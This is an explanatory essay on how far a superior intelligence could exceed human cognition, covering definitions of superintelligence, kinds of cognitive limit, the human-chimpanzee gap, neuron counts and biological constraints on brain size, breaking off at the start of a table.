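# How far a superior intelligence could exceed human cognition, and whether human cognition is near a ceiling

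## What "smarter than human" means, and four kinds of limit

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Writers on the subject disagree about how far it could exceed people, and some suspect that human cognition is already near the limit. The question is easier to handle if we ask how much any mind could outperform particular people at their own work, such as the best living mathematician, the best negotiator, or the person with the best record of forecasting wars and elections. We can also ask which kinds of work leave any room for improvement.

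### Bostrom's definition and his three forms

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass the intellectual activities of any person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the current term its usual meaning in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he applied it to any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Elsewhere in the book he makes the comparison with "the best current human minds", and he concedes, as Wilks (2019) noted in a lecture, that the definition is vague. The definition has to cover many domains because, as Wilks pointed out, computers have long outperformed people in narrow fields from arithmetic to chess. Without that requirement, it would include a pocket calculator. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, quote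 both Good and Bostrom to attack the way of thinking they share.

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. His example is a brain emulation, a program that reproduces the working of a human brain, running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reprints his passage in which an emulation at ten thousand times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The thesis need not be any better than a human one. An afternoon is about right, since four hours at that speed give the emulation 40,000 hours, or about four and a half years, of thinking without sleep.

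A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. Companies and academic fields are weak existing versions. Bostrom imagines an organisation with a vast staff of well-coordinated knowledge workers who together can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology. Intelligence in his sense does not include wisdom, so this organisation might still get a few of the largest questions wrong and collapse, as he says in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence*, Pollock's notes on the book.

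A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, whether or not it is faster at the rest. Bostrom looks for examples among problems whose parts all depend on one another, so that nobody can check one step separately. He suggests some strategic planning, some scientific breakthroughs and perhaps a good deal of philosophy. He compares the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. This form of superintelligence is the hardest to illustrate, because a fully convincing example would be a thought that no human has managed to have.

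*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares the kinds of improvement to a baker baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. The guide also gives reasons to rank speed above numbers. A group has to split its task into parts that members can do at the same time, and its members have to spend effort communicating, whereas a single fast mind does neither. Groups bring together people with different knowledge, but a fast mind could try different approaches in turn.

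Bostrom thinks the three forms differ in "direct reach", meaning the problems each can solve as it stands, but share the same "indirect reach", because any one of them could eventually build the others. Someone who doubts that any mind could think much better than Newton can therefore still accept that superintelligence is possible through speed and numbers alone.

### A higher bar

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, uses a more demanding definition. It reserves "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. For example, it should outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, a total of hundreds of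 thousands of working years, and should do so in a tenth of the time or less.

The experts in this contest may use only the technology and knowledge available in 2010. Without a cutoff, the human standard would keep rising as tools improved, and in the extreme case a group of humans could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem. Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system superintelligent when it performs as well alone as it does with help from a large group of humans. They set that definition aside, partly because it could make the standard much higher still.

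The two definitions classify some possible machines differently. A system that clearly outperformed every individual specialist at their own work, but not the combined effort of a research field, would meet Bostrom's definition but not the definition of ASI. Bostrom also defines a higher level, "strong superintelligence", which he places far above the combined intellect of present humanity. A forecast that superintelligence is near, or that it is impossible, means little unless the forecaster specifies which definition it uses.

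### Four limits

The claim that human thinking is near a ceiling is similarly ambiguous, because at least four things could be the ceiling.

The limit of brains is the best that tissue built from neurons could do. Bostrom thinks humans are far below it. He writes that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", because we filled that niche by arriving first and didn't need to be well adapted to it. He infers this from the order of events and doesn't measure how much better brains could be. A person may still come close to the limit in particular skills. A prodigy who has practised mental arithmetic since childhood might be near the most that neurons can do with numbers, but far from the best possible performance. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that people cannot calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, which a computer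 does immediately.

The physical limit is the best that any hardware could do under the laws of physics. Genewein and colleagues list several parts of it: the speed of light caps how fast signals travel, erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, and other bounds cap the speed of computation and the information that a finite space can hold. Hardware at this limit would not guarantee good thinking. They note that brute-force search, which tries every option in turn, fails at chess and at nearly every other serious problem, however much computing power it has.

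The task limit is the best possible performance on a given task. An adult who knows noughts and crosses has reached it, because she never loses and no mind could do better against a careful opponent. Her brain is presumably still far from the physical limit. Logic sets some task limits. For example, no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Other limits come from chance and missing information, which cause irreducible error, the error that remains in a prediction however able the predictor, given the information available. Someone who calls a fair coin before the toss will be wrong half the time in the long run, and a superintelligence with the same information will do no better. Better instruments can lower such an error by supplying new information, which in effect changes the task.

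The limit of understanding is the boundary, if there is one, of what a human mind could grasp with unlimited time and aids. Almost nobody can multiply two fifty-digit numbers without paper, so the task is at or beyond the limit of most brains. But it is well inside the limit of understanding, because anyone who knows long multiplication can do it on paper in an evening. If Bostrom's comparison with the dogs is fair, philosophy is the opposite case, because people doing it are near the edge of what they can grasp, even though far better hardware is physically possible.

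Arguments go wrong when they treat evidence for one of these limits as evidence for another. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) reasons that every physical quantity in the universe seems to be finite, so intelligence must be finite too, and then asks why humans could not already be at the maximum. The first step is plausible, but it gives no reason to place the physical limit near the human level. Kelly's question is still a fair challenge to people who assume without argument that the limit is remote. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least where many systems work together, because machines can gain speed, memory and copies in ways that brains cannot. But they admit that their list of limits does not settle whether a superintelligence could do particular things, such as "curing" ageing or restoring the pre-industrial climate.

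### Why the distance has no single unit

Even with the limits separated, nobody can state the distance between two minds as one number. Speed can be measured in multiples and a collective by its number of members, but *Superintelligence 5* observes that it is not obvious how to multiply quality by any factor. Its example is the search for a fact on the internet. A person who worked ten times faster would find the fact in a tenth of the time, and ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one of them, but ten times the quality has no agreed meaning.

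Results do not supply a common unit either. In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their score against each other, and forecasters have measures of error, but there is no way to convert one measure into the other. Results also may not show a large difference in ability. Two competent players of noughts and crosses will draw every game, even if one is a superintelligence.

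How far one mind exceeds another depends on whether we measure computing power or ability. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, a leading believer in rapid progress, told Kelly that each additional level of ability takes an exponential improvement in computation. On that view, a machine with a thousand times the computing power of another might be only a few levels ahead. Whether real systems behave this way is an open question, and Genewein and colleagues allow for capability that grows anywhere between linearly and exponentially over time as computing power multiplies.

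There is one serious attempt at a universal score. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are also among the writers of *From AGI to ASI*, proposed in 2007 to measure an agent's intelligence by its average success over all tasks that a computer could simulate. In symbols:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment together with its rewards, V is the total reward the agent can expect there, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count the most. A theoretical agent called AIXI attains the maximum score, which gives a precise meaning to "the most intelligent possible agent". AIXI does best on the weighted average across environments, but other agents can do better in particular ones.

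No computer can calculate either the score or AIXI's behaviour exactly. The weights also depend on the programming language used to write the programs. Theorists usually ignore this because changing the language changes program lengths by no more than a fixed number of bits. But a difference of twenty bits changes a task's weight about a millionfold, which matters a lot when comparing two actual minds on tasks people care about. Genewein and colleagues use the score only for orientation and acknowledge that the choice of language may have practical consequences.

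### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Kelly draws a much stronger conclusion from the lack of a unit. He argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence is not a single dimension. He asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a gorilla, a parrot and a squirrel. Zoologists have no scale for ranking them. He says a squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could match, but is dim in other ways. He also argues from engineering that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist.

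Chilson and Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, make the more careful case. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are so many possible goals and environments that any single score requires someone to sort them into types and weight them. A system might score 3.56 under one model and very differently under another that is about equally plausible. They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with failures few humans would commit. An odd mistake therefore does little to show that a system lacks general ability, just as optical illusions do little to show that people lack it, and a high IQ test score does equally little to show that a system has it. They predict that as long as the architecture of machines differs from that of brains, people will probably keep some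 strengths, and that a superintelligence that beats people at virtually everything is less likely than a very powerful but uneven system.

The argument about weights is sound, and it rules out statements such as "ten times smarter than Einstein" unless the speaker says what is ten times greater. But one mind can still be called smarter than another. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly, gives the example of a centre fielder in baseball, who has to run, throw, judge pitches and hit. These are separate skills, and every major-league centre fielder is far better than the writer at each of them. If one mind likewise scores higher than another on every item of a list, it has the higher total under every set of positive weights.

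One reader commented on the post that people know the component skills of a centre fielder but have no comparable list for intelligence. That is a difficulty for anyone who wants to cover all possible tasks. It is smaller for Bostrom's definition, which concerns domains of interest to humans. But because he says "virtually" all such domains, some of the weighting problem remains. A machine that is ahead in ninety domains out of a hundred is superior only if the other ten do not count for too much.

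Kelly's trade-offs apply when a designer has fixed resources. They are less of an obstacle than they seem, because a mind with more memory, speed and training can be better at everything than a mind with less. A digital system could also keep specialists. Genewein and colleagues describe tuning one copy for a particular job and then running as many duplicates as needed.

The philosophical argument gives less support than it seems to for the prediction that humans will keep some strengths. A different architecture is a good reason to expect a system's abilities to be uneven, but a weaker reason to expect the lowest of them to fall below the human level, since abilities can vary widely and still all exceed it. The weaknesses that Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite, such as unreliable reading of everyday visual scenes and poor manual dexterity, are those of systems from a particular period, and only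 tests of later systems can show which of them last.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would be extremely dangerous, agree with critics that intelligence is not a simple scalar. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they also grant that more hardware will not always produce a smarter machine, and that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power. They reply that animal intelligence is not a scalar either, yet humans far outdo chimpanzees. They add that complications and bottlenecks give no reason to expect machines to stall close to the human range.

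This answers Kelly's charge of meaninglessness, because it supplies an actual pair of minds with a wide gap between them, even though there is no agreed unit for measuring it. It is weaker evidence that another mind could exceed ours by a comparable amount. How much we can infer about that from the human lead over one species depends on what produced the lead.

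## The gap between humans and other animals as a guide

The lineages that led to humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six or seven million years ago. People have since spread over every continent and landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees survive in the African forests that people have left standing. Many writers infer from this history how far a superintelligence could outdo us. Their argument has three premises:

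1. A modest change in brains separates humans from chimpanzees.
2. That change gave humans enormously more power.
3. Human brains are not at the limit of what a mind can be.

They conclude that another modest change, this time perhaps in a machine, could open another gap of the same size.

The claim that a similar gap could exist between a superior intelligence and humans requires little more than the absence of a known barrier. Forecasting such a gap also requires assuming that greater intelligence will keep bringing greater power, as it did for humans. Most of the disagreement about the analogy concerns this unstated assumption.

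### Yudkowsky's scale and his argument from evolution

In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky describes a scale of intelligence that he used to draw as a line in his lectures. He writes that in everyday life the scale seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. He instead placed a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end, with the last two almost touching, and continued the line far to the right. He argues that the village idiot and Einstein have the same brain parts and differ at most by some minor genetic tuning, whereas a chimpanzee's brain has a different design. When he showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far off to the right.

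Yudkowsky and Hofstadter could both be right, because the line has no agreed unit. Yudkowsky was measuring differences in brain design, and Hofstadter was presumably thinking of what the two people could do. A small difference in design need not mean a small difference in ability, and the argument from chimpanzees itself depends on a modest change in brains having enormous effects. Magnus Vinding points out in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that in chess, the range from human beginner to world champion is much wider than the estimated range from champion to perfect play. The line also has no real examples at its right-hand end. Yudkowsky fills that end with planet-sized computers and other minds from science fiction, and admits that generalising from fiction is a fallacy.

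Yudkowsky gives his evidence in a longer work, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which argues from the history of the hominids, meaning humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the chimpanzee line. Evolution improved hominid brains by the same process throughout, keeping useful mutations without planning ahead. If each improvement in intelligence had been much harder to find than the one before, progress should have slowed drastically, with each step taking perhaps ten times as long as the last. He sees no sign of this in the record. He reasons that if such a crude process kept producing gains, intelligent designers trying to improve minds should find more of them, and faster.

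Yudkowsky also argues from energy use. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy supply. If a mutation let it do the same work on 19 per cent, and extra thinking had little further value, the brain would shrink and the body would use the saved energy elsewhere. Hominid brains instead grew to around four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He concludes that better ways of processing information ("algorithms") had made additional brain tissue more valuable.

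This is reasonable evidence that the returns to intelligence did not collapse between ape and human, but weaker evidence about what lies beyond us. Yudkowsky concedes that the record supports almost no quantitative conclusions, and he thinks that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over the period. If it did, intelligence could have improved at a steady rate despite diminishing returns, because stronger selection could have offset them. Evolution also selects for having offspring, which is a poor measure of the power at issue, since, as Yudkowsky notes, the mathematician John von Neumann, reputedly one of the cleverest people who ever lived, had one child.

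### How much the brain changed

Researchers can check the claim that the change in brains was modest by counting neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a method that estimates their number by turning brain tissue into a suspension of loose cell nuclei. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reports an average of 86 billion neurons in a human brain of 1.5 kilograms. The relationship she had found between brain size and neuron number in other primates predicts 93 billion for a brain of that weight. A rodent brain enlarged to the same weight would hold only about 12 billion. The human brain is therefore roughly what one would get by enlarging a monkey's.

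| | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | about 400 g | 28 billion (predicted) | 6 to 7 billion |
| Gorilla | about 500 g | 33 billion (predicted) | 9 billion |
| Human | about 1,500 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | over 4,000 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

The whole-brain figures for the apes are predictions from the primate rules, given in Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013). The apes' cortical figures come from her statement on *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016), a study she directed. All such counts are approximate. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, lists three studies whose average counts for the human cortex range from about 10 billion to 21 billion neurons.

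Total neuron count can mislead, as the elephant shows. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) found that an elephant brain has three times as many neurons as a human brain, but that 97.5 per cent of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that plays a large part in controlling movement. The elephant's cortex has only 5.6 billion neurons, according to *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?*, slightly fewer than the chimpanzee's.

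Humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees in the whole brain and about two and a half times as many in the cortex. The proportions differ less than people once thought. The prefrontal region, often associated with planning and judgement, holds about 8 per cent of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates, according to *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons*. The genetic change behind the increase in neurons may also have been small. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that slight differences in gene regulation contributed to the larger human brain by prolonging growth before birth.

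This evidence supports the premise as far as the brain's materials are concerned. But cell counts don't show how the cells work together, and Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference lies there. He argues that if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early hominid with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's, had been enough to produce a human, humans would have evolved sooner, because an organ's size can change quickly under strong selection. Herculano-Houzel also allows that wiring and the relative size of particular areas may differ. No one has measured how much the algorithms changed, so calling the whole change modest assumes that the algorithmic part was small.

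Herculano-Houzel expects ability to rise exponentially with the number of neurons, possibly with thresholds, because neurons work in combination. If she is right, tripling a large brain could add much more ability than tripling a small one, which would help the analogy. But she says the gains are hard to quantify. Comparisons among people cannot settle whether she is right. She warns that a rule that holds across species need not hold across individuals, and Yudkowsky notes that von Neumann did not seem to need a brain even twice the usual size.

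### Apes and children on the same tests

Neuron counts don't show what the extra neurons do. In 2007, Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues published in *Science* one of the broadest direct comparisons of human and ape cognition. They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The tests about the physical world included keeping track of a reward after the experimenter moved it, judging which of two quantities was larger, and choosing a tool that would work. The social tests included following a person's gaze, using a pointing gesture to find hidden food, and copying a demonstration of how to get a reward out of a tube.

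The children and the chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tests, with about 68 per cent correct, and the orangutans scored 59 per cent. On the social tests, the children scored about 74 per cent and both species of ape only about 35 per cent. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that young humans have a particular talent for learning from other people, rather than more of every mental ability, and that this talent helps them acquire the rest.

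The result is striking because children that age have had no schooling and little time to benefit from the knowledge around them. But the experimenters were human, so the apes had to read the gestures of another species while the children dealt with their own. Children of two and a half are also far from their adult ability, so equal scores at that age do not show that adult humans and adult chimpanzees would reason equally well about physical things if both had grown up without teachers.

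In the same year, a chimpanzee seemed to beat people outright on a memory test. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa, at Kyoto University, had taught several chimpanzees the order of the numerals from 1 to 9. In their hardest test, five numerals appeared briefly at random places on a touchscreen before turning into white squares, which the subject had to touch in the order of the numerals they had replaced. When the numerals stayed visible for 650 milliseconds, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu and a group of university students both got about 80 per cent of the trials right. At 210 milliseconds, which is too short for the eyes to move around the screen, the students fell to about 40 per cent, while Ayumu stayed at about 80.

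Ayumu's performance is weak evidence that chimpanzees have better working memory (what a mind holds and manipulates at one moment) than humans, though writers on the analogy, including Vinding, often cite it as proof. Ayumu had done the task for a very long time, and the students had not. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported in 2009 that people who practised reached his level, and a year later Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported that two practised students did better than he had. The groups were tiny, but a few such people are enough to refute the claim that no human could do it. Ayumu remains an impressive case of what a chimpanzee can learn. His case also shows how easily a comparison of minds can become a comparison of training, which is also a risk when comparing humans with machines.

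### Better reasoners or better learners

Researchers who accept these results still disagree about what produced the gap, and the analogy predicts different things depending on who is right.

In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued that the difference lies in the individual mind. They held that animals notice how things look and what tends to follow what, but that only humans reason about a relationship separately from the things it connects. A chimpanzee can learn to choose a cup that looks like the one it has just seen, but it is much harder for it to recognise that two identical cups are like two identical shoes because the items in each pair match. Some trained chimpanzees pass such tests, but Penn and colleagues think the animals may do so by noticing how much the items in each pair differ in appearance. Newton's comparison of a falling apple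 with the Moon requires reasoning about the relationship itself, since the two look nothing alike and share only their relation to the Earth.

If this is correct, a new way of thinking in individual brains produced most of the gap between humans and other animals. The analogy then applies most directly to quality superintelligence. A mind that could handle kinds of relation that no human can grasp might be ahead of us in much the same way as we are ahead of other animals.

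Tomasello and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich give most of the credit to cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that each generation inherits and improves. Tomasello compares it to a ratchet because the improvements are retained. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Henrich collects stories of European explorers who starved or fell ill in places where local people lived comfortably. The explorers had the same brains but lacked the local knowledge. He also describes groups that lost technology. After an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older and more knowledgeable members of an isolated Inuit community in north-west Greenland, the survivors no longer knew how to build kayaks and went without them for about forty years, until migrants showed them how. One commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post that questions the analogy, recommends Henrich's book and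 says that he has a physics degree but doesn't know how to make bronze.

The timing of human success fits this explanation. People with modern anatomy have existed for at least 200,000 years, but farming is only about 12,000 years old and writing about 5,000. Human power grew from the first farms to nuclear weapons with little or no change in the brain. This supports the main point of the writer David Chapman, whom another commenter quotes, though he exaggerates in saying that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Long before farming, people used fire, hunted large animals with spears and crossed open sea to Australia. Yudkowsky himself attributes the difference between the eleventh and twenty-first centuries mostly to time, in which one discovery could build on another.

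If the cultural explanation is right, a single brilliant machine without access to what others know would achieve fairly little, much as a human raised alone would. A machine that has read most of what people have written starts with their accumulated knowledge. How far it then pulled ahead would depend on how quickly it and its copies could add to that knowledge and share the additions. The gap between humans and machines could therefore still be large, but it would come more from collective superintelligence than from one superior mind, and it would take time to open wherever new knowledge has to come from trial and error in the world.

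Yudkowsky acknowledges that the more of human power we attribute to large populations and writing, the less is left for better brains to explain. He replies that the causes depend on each other. He thinks that chimpanzees able to transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still never understand linear algebra "even in a million years". Some evidence supports him. Researchers have raised chimpanzees among people and taught them signs or symbols for years, but none has gone on to mathematics, which suggests that culture is of limited use to a brain that cannot absorb it. The explorers show that a human brain is also of limited use without culture.

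When two causes multiply in this way, there is no fact about how much of the result is due to each. We can still ask what would happen if one improved while the other stayed the same. The human past suggests that better culture with the same brains can increase power by many factors of ten. Nobody has seen much better brains join an existing technological culture. Questions about superintelligence are about that case, which the chimpanzee comparison does not cover.

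### Steps that cannot be repeated

Vinding uses the cultural explanation to argue against the analogy itself. In his view, modern people differ from chimpanzees in two ways: they have a symbolic language in which they can represent and develop complex ideas, and they improve on the inventions of their ancestors. He regards both as steps from zero to one, since chimpanzees do neither. A species can go from no physics to some physics only once. Its physics can still become more accurate, but because our theories already predict the motion of the planets very well, he thinks no later refinement could compare with the original step. He says the same of biology, where the discovery of evolution by natural selection cannot be repeated.

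He concludes that future machines will not be as incomprehensible to us as politics is to a chimpanzee, since we have abstract concepts that apply to minds in general. (The stronger claim that humans could understand anything that can be understood is known as universality.) He also concludes that a better design for one machine is unlikely to give it a sudden lead over the rest of the world, because humans did not get their lead from a single improved brain. He says that none of this is a reason for complacency about AI.

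An obvious objection is that Vinding lists the steps already taken and assumes that no others exist. Yudkowsky had answered a similar argument earlier by observing that every improvement in a sense happens only once, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, yet such improvements have kept coming. He is willing to believe that hominids crossed important thresholds, but he doubts that such a young species is already 99 per cent of the way over them, and he doubts even more that every large threshold is in the past. His candidates for future thresholds include a mind's ability to rewrite its own program or to copy a complete skill into another mind.

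Yudkowsky also gives the best objection to his own position, which is that the first bit of sharing may be worth more than all the rest. In the simplest version, a society's achievement is the number of its members multiplied by the share of their thinking that others can build on. A thousand individuals who pass on 1 per cent of their thinking then score 10, while a hundred million who pass on nothing score 0. But a thousand who pass on everything score only 1,000, far less than a hundred million who pass on 1 per cent and score a million. Similarly, a few machines that communicate perfectly might achieve far less than billions of people who communicate poorly.

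That calculation holds only while there are few machines, and a program is much easier to copy than a person. Yudkowsky also argues from history that if the great gain came from being able to share knowledge at all, speech and writing should have brought the largest returns, but the printing press and the industrial revolution seem to have brought larger ones. The comparison is rough, because the press depended on writing and much else changed in the same centuries. It is still some evidence against the view that once a species can share knowledge, sharing it better brings only minor gains.

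Vinding's own account is hard to reconcile with a finished step. He stresses that the leap did not happen when humans and chimpanzees diverged, but unfolded gradually through human history and has "continued to accelerate in recent centuries". A process that is still accelerating may have a long way to go. The starting point was also not quite zero, since chimpanzees learn some tool use from one another and neighbouring groups have different customs. If their culture is a faint version of ours, the human lead is itself largely quantitative. Vinding classes future improvements as merely quantitative, but that does not limit how large they could be.

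More steps might exist, but the reply doesn't show that they do, and the candidates on Yudkowsky's list might turn out to be worth less than language was. Vinding has shown that the human lead is no evidence for another leap of the same kind, but he has not ruled one out.

### One pair of species

The analogy also rests on a very small sample. The post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* looks at other animals of different intelligence that live side by side. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than the leopards and lions that share some of their range, but they don't dominate them or reshape the landscape for their own purposes, and big cats quite often kill them. The post's author, who writes that he is no expert, knows of no general pattern in which the cleverest animal in a region controls it. He infers that there is a qualitative divide between humans and all other animals, and that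 differences in intelligence matter far less between animals on the same side of it.

Herculano-Houzel's neuron estimates allow a cleaner test of intelligence than comparing chimpanzees with leopards, because a leopard is much stronger than a chimpanzee in a fight. By her estimates, humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, and gorillas about three times as many as baboons. Gorillas outperform monkeys in tests of cognition, but this gave them no control over the world, and they now survive only where people let them. Extinct species fit the same pattern. She estimates that *Australopithecus* and its close relatives had 27 to 35 billion neurons and that *Homo erectus* had 62 billion, well over half the modern human number. *Homo erectus* lasted for more than a million years and spread across much of Africa and Asia, but its stone tools changed very little in that time.

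Most of the increases in brainpower that we know about brought a modest gain in power or none that we can detect, but one series of increases led to a species that controls the planet. This is what a threshold would look like, and it means we can't infer a steady relationship between intelligence and power from the animal kingdom. The pattern also gives little support to the view that machines would gain only slightly from being cleverer than us, because the small gains occurred among animals that had nothing comparable to human language, science and industry. A cleverer mind that joined human society could use all three from the start.

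The post's author considers it an open question whether a second divide lies between us and some possible machine, and he has seen no argument that would justify 90 per cent confidence in one. The animal evidence alone cannot raise or lower that figure much. Humans show that one species can far surpass its nearest relatives with a brain made of the same materials. To learn whether a machine could surpass us in a similar way, we have to look at the particular ways in which a mind might be better than a human one, beginning with whether evolution left any of them unused.

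## Whether evolution left room for a better brain

The braincase in the human lineage tripled in size in about three million years, according to *Messing with the mind*, but it has not grown since modern humans appeared. Growth may have stopped because a larger brain would not think better, or for a reason unrelated to thinking, such as a shortage of food. Only the first explanation would imply that human cognition is near the limit of what brains can do.

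### Birth and food

The best-known explanation is the birth canal. A baby's head has to pass through a ring of bone, and a wider ring has drawbacks for the mother. The traditional account holds that it makes walking less efficient, but Grunstra, Betti and colleagues (2023), in *There is an obstetrical dilemma*, find only a weak link between hip width and the energy a woman spends on walking. They add that a wider canal raises the risk of pelvic floor disorders, in which the muscles fail to hold the organs in place. Fossil evidence is consistent with their account. *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion* reports that the parts of the pelvis that matter for birth are remarkably similar in Neanderthal and modern women, while the parts that matter for walking differ.

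Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, fitted models of newborns' heads into three-dimensional reconstructions of the mother's pelvis in many primate species. Humans have the tightest fit of any ape, but a newborn squirrel monkey's head is larger than the opening it has to pass through. In one captive colony of squirrel monkeys, 16 per cent of infants were stillborn. A species can evidently survive heavy losses at birth. The birth canal also limits only the newborn's head, and the human brain grows mostly after birth. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, therefore thinks the pelvis is unlikely to limit adult brain size.

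Food was a more serious limit, because the brain uses a fifth of the body's energy but makes up only 2 per cent of its weight. In Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the science writer Douglas Fox reports Herculano-Houzel's argument that the great apes already had as much brain as their diet could sustain. Their brains use about 9 per cent of their calories, and they have to forage for up to eight hours a day. She believes humans could support more neurons only because they learned to cook, which releases more energy from the same food.

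The energy needed for a larger brain would have been prohibitive for a forager, but it need not be today. Hofman puts the brain's output at 15 watts. At that rate, doubling the brain's tissue would require about 310 extra kilocalories a day, or three to four slices of bread.

### The wiring of a larger brain

A neuron sends signals along an axon, a thin fibre that can reach across the brain. Connecting every neuron directly to every other would take 90 one-way lines for ten neurons and 380 for twenty. Brains avoid needing so much wiring by connecting neurons mostly to their neighbours. Laughlin and Sejnowski (2003), in *Communication in Neuronal Networks*, estimate that two neurons in the same millimetre-wide column of cortex have about a one in a hundred chance of a direct connection, and that two distant neurons have a one in a million chance.

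Even with so few long connections, wiring takes up a growing share of the cortex as brains get larger. The volume of white matter, which consists of the long fibres, rises as roughly the 4/3 power of that of grey matter, which holds the cell bodies and local circuits. Zhang and Sejnowski explain the exponent by geometry in *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter*. The number of long fibres grows in proportion to the volume of grey matter and their average length grows as its cube root, so their total volume grows as the 4/3 power. White matter fills 6 per cent of the cortex in a hedgehog and 44 per cent in a human. If human grey matter doubled, the white matter would grow about two and a half times and take up about half of the cortex.

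Signals also take longer to travel along longer axons. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but Fox reports that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and adds only about 40 per cent to its speed. This matches the rule for axons without fatty insulation, whose speed rises with the square root of their width. Doubling the speed of such an axon would require making it four times as wide, so it would fill sixteen times the volume.

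Insulated axons gain more speed from extra thickness than uninsulated ones do. Ruthig, Edler von der Planitz and colleagues (2025), in *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons*, measured about 400,000 fibres from the brains of five elderly donors. Fibres joining the two hemispheres were about a quarter thicker than those joining neighbouring regions. By a standard formula, they should carry signals about a quarter faster, but each takes up about 60 per cent more space. According to *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, most axons are about as thin in large brains as in small ones, and only a few are thicker.

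### Thin axons and noise

If larger brains have wiring problems, a brain might instead improve by packing more and smaller parts into the same space. Ion channels limit how small those parts can be. These are protein pores that produce the brain's electrical signals by letting charged atoms through the cell's membrane, and they are so small that the random motion of heat can open them by accident. A thick axon has thousands of channels, so one accidental opening has little effect, but a very thin axon has so few that one can set off a false signal.

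In *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, Faisal and Laughlin (2007) simulated the individual ion channels in axons. An axon 0.2 micrometres wide produced about one false signal a second, and the timing of signals drifted as they travelled. After two millimetres, each signal had lost about a quarter of its information. The rate of false signals rises exponentially as axons get thinner, making communication impossible below 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres. Axons wider than 0.5 micrometres are reliable.

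Fox quotes Laughlin as putting the width at which axons become hopelessly noisy higher, at 0.15 to 0.2 micrometres. That is closer to the width at which false signals first appear, which BioNumbers' *Diameters of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear* lists as 0.15 micrometres for one common type of mammalian neuron. The cortex's local axons average 0.3 micrometres, about three times the absolute minimum but only twice the width at which false signals begin, so how much room is left for thinner axons depends on which limit applies.

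More reliable neurons would use more energy. Laughlin and Sejnowski calculate that doubling the strength of a signal relative to the noise takes four times as many channels and four times the energy. They estimate that the energy supply already keeps the average neuron in the human cortex below one signal a second. *Functional trade-offs in white matter axonal scaling* (2008) gives a higher limit of about seven a second, averaged over all axons. Both figures are far below the hundreds of signals a second that a single neuron can briefly produce.

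### How large a brain could usefully be

Several researchers have combined these constraints into models of a larger human brain. Hofman reviews their results, which the table lists in order of size.

| Brain volume | What the models predict |
|---|---|
| about 1,500 cm³ | The present human brain |
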